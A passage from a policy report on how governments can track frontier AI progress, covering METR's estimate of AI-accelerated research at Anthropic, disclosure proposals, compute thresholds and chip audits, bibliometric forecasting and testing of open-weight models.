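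The split of compute between experiments and products would also indicate how much a company values its research. A company that moves compute from paying customers to its own research presumably expects the research to be worth more than the lost sales. But the split alone doesn't show whether people or AI systems chose and ran the experiments.

Companies' unreleased models can also reveal acceleration that outsiders would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The company's internal models rule that out. Including the most recent of them raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

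The gap between the best internal model and the best public one is still an incomplete measure. It can widen simply because a company delays a release, and it doesn't reflect how intensively companies use their own models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers, and can therefore do far more even with the same model.

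### The estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), over eleven weeks a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

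METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

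When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The result also may not extend to work that is harder to grade. Epoch AI cautions that its evidence of acceleration came mostly from programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Still, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Readers cannot check how METR reached its judgement about AI's role,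 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for research. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. But a company whose researchers have four times as many ideas to test has good reason to buy more compute. If it buys four times as much, progress becomes four times as fast, and nearly half of the improvement comes from the compute. Tadepalli calculates that counting such purchases brings AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic below 50%.

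Part of this dispute is about definitions, since AI would also be the reason for buying the extra compute. The distinction still matters in practice, because if progress depends heavily on research compute, a government can track that progress by monitoring chips and data centres. Tadepalli argues that his result supports rules restricting that compute.

Doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, set out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

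1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need a still larger speed-up to keep the same pace, perhaps ten times.

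Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. But METR guessed in a July note that a speed-up of about 3.5 times would double the pace of research and development. The formula Tadepalli uses gives the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. The lower figure seems to leave out both the progress that comes from training compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. An official who reads that researchers are "four times faster" therefore needs to know which calculation to apply before drawing conclusions about AI progress.

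Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed 2 overall, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had acknowledged in its stock market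 listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra believed that it already had.

Few forecasters had expected such a rapid change. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal.

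### The ARI disclosure framework

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the law to require companies to give the government this information. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on ARI's framework for disclosing AI's role in developing new models. ARI's broader blueprint from August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, sets out how such a requirement would work.

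ARI's proposal would apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report to a federal regulator every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. ARI adapted this arrangement from the quarterly and urgent reports that publicly traded American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

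The quarterly reports would cover four categories of research activity. For each, a developer would state the share of compute it devotes to autonomous work and other figures that an auditor can check. It could add its own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work its AI systems had done, but only to supplement those figures. It would also report how much of the AI systems' output people had reviewed and whether that review was meaningful. ARI's test for meaningful review includes whether reviewers can stop an action before it takes effect and whether the work arrives slowly enough for them to assess it properly.

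The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator would publish an annual report combining the companies' data. If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the company's internal records or hire an accredited auditor to do so. ARI would penalise companies for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

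The plan's best feature is that it requires figures auditors can check, since self-reported speed-ups differ so widely. Compute shares still need careful interpretation, because a company could raise its share by running AI agents on work of little value. The urgent reports are also important because, at METR's latest rate, the time horizon would grow by nearly 80% between quarterly filings. How useful these reports are depends on what counts as a "material" change, and ARI leaves much of the detail to regulators.

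### Whether the methods exist

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal law because its most important requirements depend on methods nobody has yet developed, including metrics for recursive self-improvement. The institute expects this work to take several years and objects that the blueprint covers it in single sentences. The same objection applies to other proposals, including the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act now before Congress. If a law relied on an untested metric, companies could choose whichever method produced the most reassuring result.

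Chan and colleagues show that information can be collected before there is a perfect method. Companies could relatively easily report how many researchers they have, how they distribute compute and what share of their spending goes on compute, since they already have most of the records. Together, these figures could show whether AI was taking over more of the research, though none of them would prove that AI systems were improving themselves in a loop.

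ARI would write broad categories into the statute and let the regulator revise the measurement rules as research changes. It also argues against waiting, because evidence on whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or stalls is now building up inside companies, where the government cannot see it. This is persuasive because measuring acceleration requires an earlier rate for comparison. METR could estimate acceleration at Anthropic only because it had scores going back to March 2024, and a government that starts collecting data late will lack that baseline.

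Governments will find it harder to decide when to act on the figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* asks what value of such a metric would indicate too much risk, and notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set levels at which its published productivity and oversight figures would trigger limits. Anthropic does have a threshold for overall progress, a doubling of the old rate, but it is well inside METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a regulator using the same threshold could not have told from METR's estimate alone whether the company had crossed it.

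## Computing power as an early signal

Evidence about computing power is available before there is a working model to test. Much of it is also held by other firms, whereas most evidence about automated research has to come from the developer. Before training a frontier model, a company has to buy or rent tens of thousands of specialised chips, house them and supply them with electricity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A gigawatt could power roughly a million American homes, so a data centre that size is hard to hide. Training costs have also been rising about 3.5-fold a year, and few companies can afford to keep up.

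### Where the evidence comes from

Chip sales are a good place to start because few firms are involved. Almost all the computing power used for AI comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Because newer chips are more powerful, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 as the unit. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled to about two million H100-equivalents.

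Import and export records show which countries AI chips go to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some frontier developers mainly rent their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI has to estimate how much each developer uses, but a cloud company's customer records show who rented which chips and for how long. An official with those records could calculate the maximum compute a customer could have used for training. The records would also reveal customers nobody was watching, which matters because Epoch AI thinks most AI compute is probably outside the leading frontier companies.

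Power and planning records give the longest warning. A developer usually has to apply for a grid connection and building permits well before the chips arrive, and satellite images then show how much of the building and its cooling equipment is in place. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so governments have more than a year's notice of a site with over twice the computing power of Colossus 2. But they can't tell from a building or its power supply whether the chips inside will be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

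Company accounts show whether a developer can pay for its plans. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But accounts usually appear after the money has been spent, and such totals combine the spending on research with the spending on serving customers.

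### Estimating the compute of a training run

The usual estimate of the compute needed for pretraining is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Only active parameters count because many models use just some of their parameters on any one token.

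Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 2×10^13 tokens requires 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which is just over the 10^26 threshold in California's law and 12 times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

A company can do this calculation before training begins. Outsiders usually can't, because developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and the size of their datasets, as Stanford HAI notes. They can instead multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the training achieves, and the length of the run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40% of that, the example above would take:

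| H100-equivalents | Time to train the example model |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | almost 2 years |
| 25,000 | 139 days |
| 100,000 | 35 days |
| 1.5 million | a little over 2 days |

Chip counts are therefore better for ruling out a large training run than for detecting one. A company with 5,000 chips is very unlikely to have trained this model, but the owner of a site like Colossus 2 could have trained it in a few days, or may not have trained it at all. Lower precision adds uncertainty because chips typically perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a company that trains in 8 bits could finish in about half the time.

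If details of the hardware are missing too, analysts can estimate compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is too imprecise to show whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. In a count that ended in mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below that level but might not be.

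### Growth and efficiency

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of 1.8×10^19 calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, an increase of about fifty million times.

This growth may be hard to sustain. Part of it came from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI found had been growing about 1.4-fold a year. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on the current trend developers will reach that limit around 2027. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production once that share is much larger.

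Progress may not slow even if growth in compute does, because developers also find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the 1.2×10^26 FLOP model after one year with about 4×10^25 FLOP, well under California's threshold. After three years, it would need about 4.4×10^24 FLOP, which is also below the EU's threshold.

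Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that methods that became available during 2026 may have tripled what developers get from the same pretraining compute. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss is only indirect evidence, because measures of capability have not sped up as much. Researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

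On 4 December 2026, Anthropic provided the clearest evidence that efficient training can keep even record-setting models below a compute threshold. Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, that figure includes reinforcement learning. Under California's definition, most of the 2026 models would not be frontier models, although Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

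Outside analysts have overestimated training compute. Nesov guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3×10^26 FLOP, but now thinks several of them used less than 10^26 FLOP. More compute can also produce disappointing results. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

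Thresholds also cover more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would have used more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. Governments would have to oversee all of them or raise the threshold. Raising it would exclude many ordinary models, but also more of the efficient, highly capable ones.

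### What weakens the signal

The formula C ≈ 6ND covers only pretraining, so, like pretraining loss, it leaves out reinforcement learning. California's threshold also counts computing power used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material changes to the model, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A regulator would therefore need the developer's records of all later training as well as the size of the original run.

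Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when people use it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2×10^12 for the example model. Generating a million tokens to work on a difficult problem therefore takes 2×10^18 FLOP, about one sixty-millionth of the model's training compute. A company can run a model a thousand times longer on one important problem, still using little compute relative to training, and may get much better results.

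Running millions of agents takes many chips, but the number of chips is a poor guide to how much work those chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, lets a small training run benefit from a big one. Competitors can also save money by copying methods that others have tested. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went on experiments and synthetic data, so a competitor that learned which experiments had worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

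Developers can also divide a training run between sites, so a government that checked each data centre separately might miss it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples of models trained across several clusters of chips. Dividing a run mainly makes it harder to detect from satellite images and power records. A cloud company could add up each customer's use across all its sites, but it would miss any computing power the customer rented from other providers.

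Smuggling is harder to correct for, because it removes chips from the records altogether. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would buy 100,000 H100s, enough to train the example model in about five weeks.

### What should a threshold count?

The California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions of frontier developers every year. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, since outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

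The disagreement over Anthropic's disclosure is about how much compute dangerous capabilities need. backslashN argues that the disclosure is very bad news for international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large clusters of chips, because developers might soon reach dangerous capabilities on clusters too small to monitor. Another commenter adds that secret projects would be easier than the designers of such agreements had assumed. Nesov replies that the disclosure covers most Claude models, but that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the original Fable took 3×10^26, a developer with methods three times as efficient would still need 10^26 to match it. The threshold would then still work for now, but another year of similar progress would lower the compute needed to about 3×10^25.

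Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, and a revenue test spares small firms and universities. According to the National Law Review, California uses one alongside a compute test, reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test alone would miss a company that had raised billions from investors and was training a powerful model but had no product to sell. It would also include large companies that do no frontier research.

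Some state legislators have proposed using spending instead of computing power. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It would cover anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any one model. Reason Foundation worries that companies will face a dozen different definitions if more states write their own.

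A spending limit for each model would become outdated even faster than a compute threshold, because chips are getting cheaper as well. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this means a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $22 million after one year and $5 million after two.

A company's total spending on AI research is a better test of whether it should report than a threshold for individual models. Total spending includes experiments that such a threshold leaves out, and a developer can't escape the test by making one model more efficient. Regulators would still need rules for dividing costs at companies like Google, where the same chips may serve many products. The test would also miss a small developer that copied others' methods cheaply.

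Capability is closest to what governments want to know, and Kaplan prefers to track it directly. But before training, developers can only predict a new model's capabilities, and afterwards its measured capability depends on which tests they use and how hard they try. If reporting duties began only when a model passed a capability test, the government would have to rely on the company to run that test properly. It would be safer to require a company to report once it reaches a threshold for either total research spending or compute, and then use capability tests to decide which models need closer attention.

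### Auditing a company's chips

A government that already knew which companies to watch could ask how they use all their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system for this, designed to verify an agreed slowdown:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, who started it and, depending on the type of work, the model, code or data involved.
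2. It converts different chips to a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to separate work that could improve capabilities from other work, such as serving customers.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a random sample of the projects it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In one invented example, research on capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. A large shift of compute from serving customers to research would be visible within weeks, even if no single training run crossed a threshold.

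Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version, but think further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. They worry particularly about companies mislabelling research on capabilities or doing it on chips outside the log. Governments could help expose hidden chips by comparing a company's reported total with suppliers' sales and cloud rental records. Those records would not help with mislabelling, which auditors could detect only by examining the work.

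## Following published research, and what it cannot reveal

A government can read published papers and download open-weight models without a company's cooperation or a law, whereas auditing a company's chips requires one or the other. Researchers publish thousands of AI papers a month, and several Chinese developers release the weights of their best models, so officials can follow much of the field this way. But they have to recognise which parts matter, and the most advanced companies now leave much of their own work unpublished.

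### Papers and citations

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. Analysts collect each paper's title, abstract, reference list, authors and their employers to map what researchers are working on and how fast each topic is growing. The simplest way to find papers on a topic is to search for keywords, but CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that good keyword lists take a long time to develop and can become outdated. A list from 2016 would have missed "transformer", the name of the design behind today's language models, because nobody used the word that way until the following year.

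Analysts can instead group papers that cite one another. The Map of Science, a tool from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), sorts hundreds of millions of publications into nearly 92,000 clusters, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Each cluster roughly corresponds to a community of researchers working on one problem, so a topic can appear on the map before it has a settled name.

In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) used such clusters to make forecasts. They counted growth as exceptional if a cluster's share of all published papers rose by at least 8% a year, usually over three years. Their score for each cluster combines four things: whether its share of publications is at its peak, how recent its papers are, whether the work they cite is becoming more recent, and how many appear in leading journals.

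They took their standard of accuracy from FUSE, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2017 to get two to five years' warning of new technologies. FUSE had borrowed the standard from weather forecasting:

CSI = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here CSI is the critical success index, TP the number of correct warnings, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed events. A forecaster who correctly warns of 50 out of 100 storms and raises 100 false alarms scores 50/200, or 25%. Meteorologists score about the same when predicting major storms three days ahead, and FUSE adopted 25% as the pass mark.

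The method passed in six of nine broad fields and did especially well in computing. Of the ten computing topics it ranked highest in 2014, eight grew exceptionally over the next three years, including the internet of things (55% a year) and software-defined networks (46%). This success is real but limited, because all ten topics had already reached their highest share of publications to date in 2014. The method picked which rising topics would keep rising, and an attentive specialist would probably have known most of them.

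The approach did less well for CSET later. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* used it in 2020 to forecast that 161 of 600 large AI clusters would grow at this rate. But when CSET checked the version built into the Map of Science, only about 10% of the clusters the model had flagged grew that fast, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. CSET has since replaced that model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. The new model did much better on historical data, but its current forecasts are for 2026 to 2028, so nobody can check them yet.

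The 2018 forecasts by Klavans and colleagues show what such methods can miss. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and by the end of 2018 both OpenAI and Google had built language models on it. Yet transformers are not among the ten highest-ranked AI topics in the forecasts, which include image captioning, hate speech detection and, in first place, generative adversarial networks, then the leading way to generate images. Some transformer papers may have been in clusters with other names, such as "word embedding", but an official with this list would have had no reason to look for them.

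Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published the diffusion method, which later overtook adversarial networks, in 2015, but it attracted little attention until others made it work well in 2020. Citation analysis measures how many other researchers have taken up an idea, so it can't detect one like this during the years when few have.

### Patents, careers and machine reading

Patents name the inventor and the owner and describe the invention in detail, but they appear late. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the first filing. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon of the best models grows 32-fold in that time. Companies can also keep a training method as a trade secret instead of patenting it. Patents are therefore more useful for following chips and robots, which competitors can buy and take apart, than training methods.

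Analysts can track where researchers work through papers, conference programmes and professional profiles. If a dozen specialists in one narrow subject join the same company, the company is probably working on that subject. If they then stop publishing, the work may be going well. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but such a silence was unusual in wartime physics. AI companies keep so much ordinary commercial work secret that their silence is much weaker evidence.

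No group of officials could read all the new AI papers. ChemistryViews reports that the number of AI and machine-learning papers published each month was doubling about every 23 months. It also describes a tool built by Mario Krenn and colleagues that links concepts in AI papers since 1994 and predicts which ones researchers will combine next. Language models can now also summarise every new preprint (a paper posted before peer review) and pick out those that report something surprising.

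Suppose 10,000 papers appear in a month and ten of them will turn out to be important. A program that finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest produces a list of about 109 papers. A small team could read that many, so the program would be very useful, but the team would still have to pick out the nine important ones. Nobody knows whether any program can find nine out of ten. To measure that, researchers would need an agreed list of papers whose importance became clear only later, and would have to make sure the program's training data did not reveal which papers became important.

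### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Experts can judge an idea before anyone has cited it. In a survey or tournament, organisers ask participants how likely specific events are, then score the answers once the results are known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, put such questions to 169 people, some experts on the risks in question and others superforecasters, who did well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

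Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A government that had planned from either forecast would have treated the event as a remote possibility.

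The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of AI scientists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who answer new questions every month. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round that asked how using AI in AI research would affect the field and the leading companies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round that asked about METR's time horizons and repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question is useful even when the answers are poor, because if most of a panel moves its forecasts forward by years within a few months, something has surprised people who follow the field closely, and officials can ask them what it was.

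### Testing open-weight models

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced two of the developer's published results to check its setup. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, President Trump's AI Action Plan calls for such evaluations of foreign AI.

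CAISI combines results from many benchmarks using a method that psychologists developed for school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model completes the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would complete about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of completing.

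CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, the model scored 74% against 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44% against 60% for Opus. A developer may have trained its model on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, so governments gain a lot from keeping some tests secret.

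UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measures the same gap for hacking. It compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The table combines its results with CAISI's measurements of overall ability.

| Open-weight model | Gap in overall ability | Gap on short hacking tasks | Gap on long simulated attacks |
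|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | about 8 months | 5 months | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | about 6 months | 4 months | just under 7 months |

For most of 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking. UK AISI sees this gap as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before anyone can download a comparable model without its safeguards. The institute thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

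Such tests describe existing models well but have been a poor guide to the next ones. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described this report in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and concluded that officials can no longer assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity.

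UK AISI had warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos's jump. Without that warning, an official might have expected a longer delay. Headlines about the gap also conflict. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing it. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put it at up to nine months. Both could be right, since the gap depends on which ability and which models are compared. A single figure for all of AI is therefore of little use to a minister worried about hacking.

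Open weights let governments test a model quickly, but governments have sometimes been slow to share the results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. By contrast, CAISI and UK AISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot made it available as a service, and four days before the weights were due to be released. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing by CAISI.

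### Intelligence on foreign laboratories

Testing a released model does not reveal what its developer is training next, or how it obtained its chips and data. Intelligence agencies can seek this information from intercepted communications, human sources, satellite images and trade records. Little of their work on AI is public. The House investigation drew on classified briefings and has a classified annex, but it also cites a public advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in September 2026.

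Officials sometimes announce conclusions without the evidence outsiders would need to judge how reliable they are. For example, Just Security reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot used advanced American chips, some of them in Thailand, and trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. If this is right, tests alone would overstate how well Moonshot could do without American technology.

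They can't check the accuracy of the agencies' forecasts of AI progress either, and past errors in forecasting secret technology give reason for caution. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Around 1960, American politicians feared that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles, but it had no such lead.

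Overestimating or underestimating another country's progress in AI can be dangerous. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a British proposal for government monitoring, argues that knowing how far other countries have got helps a government avoid racing against a rival that is not close. But an exaggerated estimate could start such a race. Agencies should therefore give their estimates as ranges and say what kind of evidence they have, even when they cannot reveal the source.

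### Less of the important work is public

AI researchers have traditionally published quickly and in full. ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* suggests that this may be starting to change. At the leading companies, it already has. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that a company may have good reasons for withholding such details, but objects that this lets private companies decide what governments can find out.

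Sometimes another group publishes a method that a company has withheld. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how to train such a model, and DeepSeek described a way to do it in January 2025. An official who read only published research would have learned how such models could be trained four months after o1's release, and longer after OpenAI had worked it out. The delay could have been much longer if no capable competitor had chosen to publish.

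CSET points out that the US government helped to fund and develop earlier technologies, so it could observe the work directly as well as through publications. Private companies now pay for most frontier AI, and a bibliometric map that ranks institutions by their papers will increasingly show who publishes rather than who leads.

### A few papers matter, and they may be cheap to produce

As the literature grows, it becomes harder to find the few ideas that change the field. Publication counts favour topics that many people can work on, and citations take time to accumulate. Even the new forecasts in the Map of Science use data only up to the end of the previous year.

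An important idea may also take few resources to discover and test. The Google team trained the larger version of the original transformer in three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2.3×10^19 FLOP, roughly one four-millionth of California's threshold of 10^26. Governments could not have detected that work through rules on large training runs or satellite searches for new data centres.

Such an idea also spreads easily. A few pages of equations and a short program can explain a new design, and a researcher who changes jobs can take it to the new employer without copying a file. A large developer could try it on its own chips within days of reading about it, and officials might see the effect only when that developer's next model performed unexpectedly well.

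A small experiment cannot always show whether an idea will matter in larger models. The transformer's first results showed better translation between English, German and French. The researchers who introduced it expected wider uses, but they had no evidence that much larger versions would write software. Many other promising designs have stopped helping when researchers made the models bigger. Someone who reported every interesting small result to the government would mostly report ideas that led nowhere.

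### Who is outside the rules

Laws that require companies to report on AI mostly apply above a threshold of compute, revenue or spending, so they rarely cover universities, independent researchers or small companies. The EU AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Lawmakers had good reasons for these limits, since a form that takes a large company's lawyers a day could take a doctoral student a month. Still, a research group could find a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute and have no duty to tell anyone.

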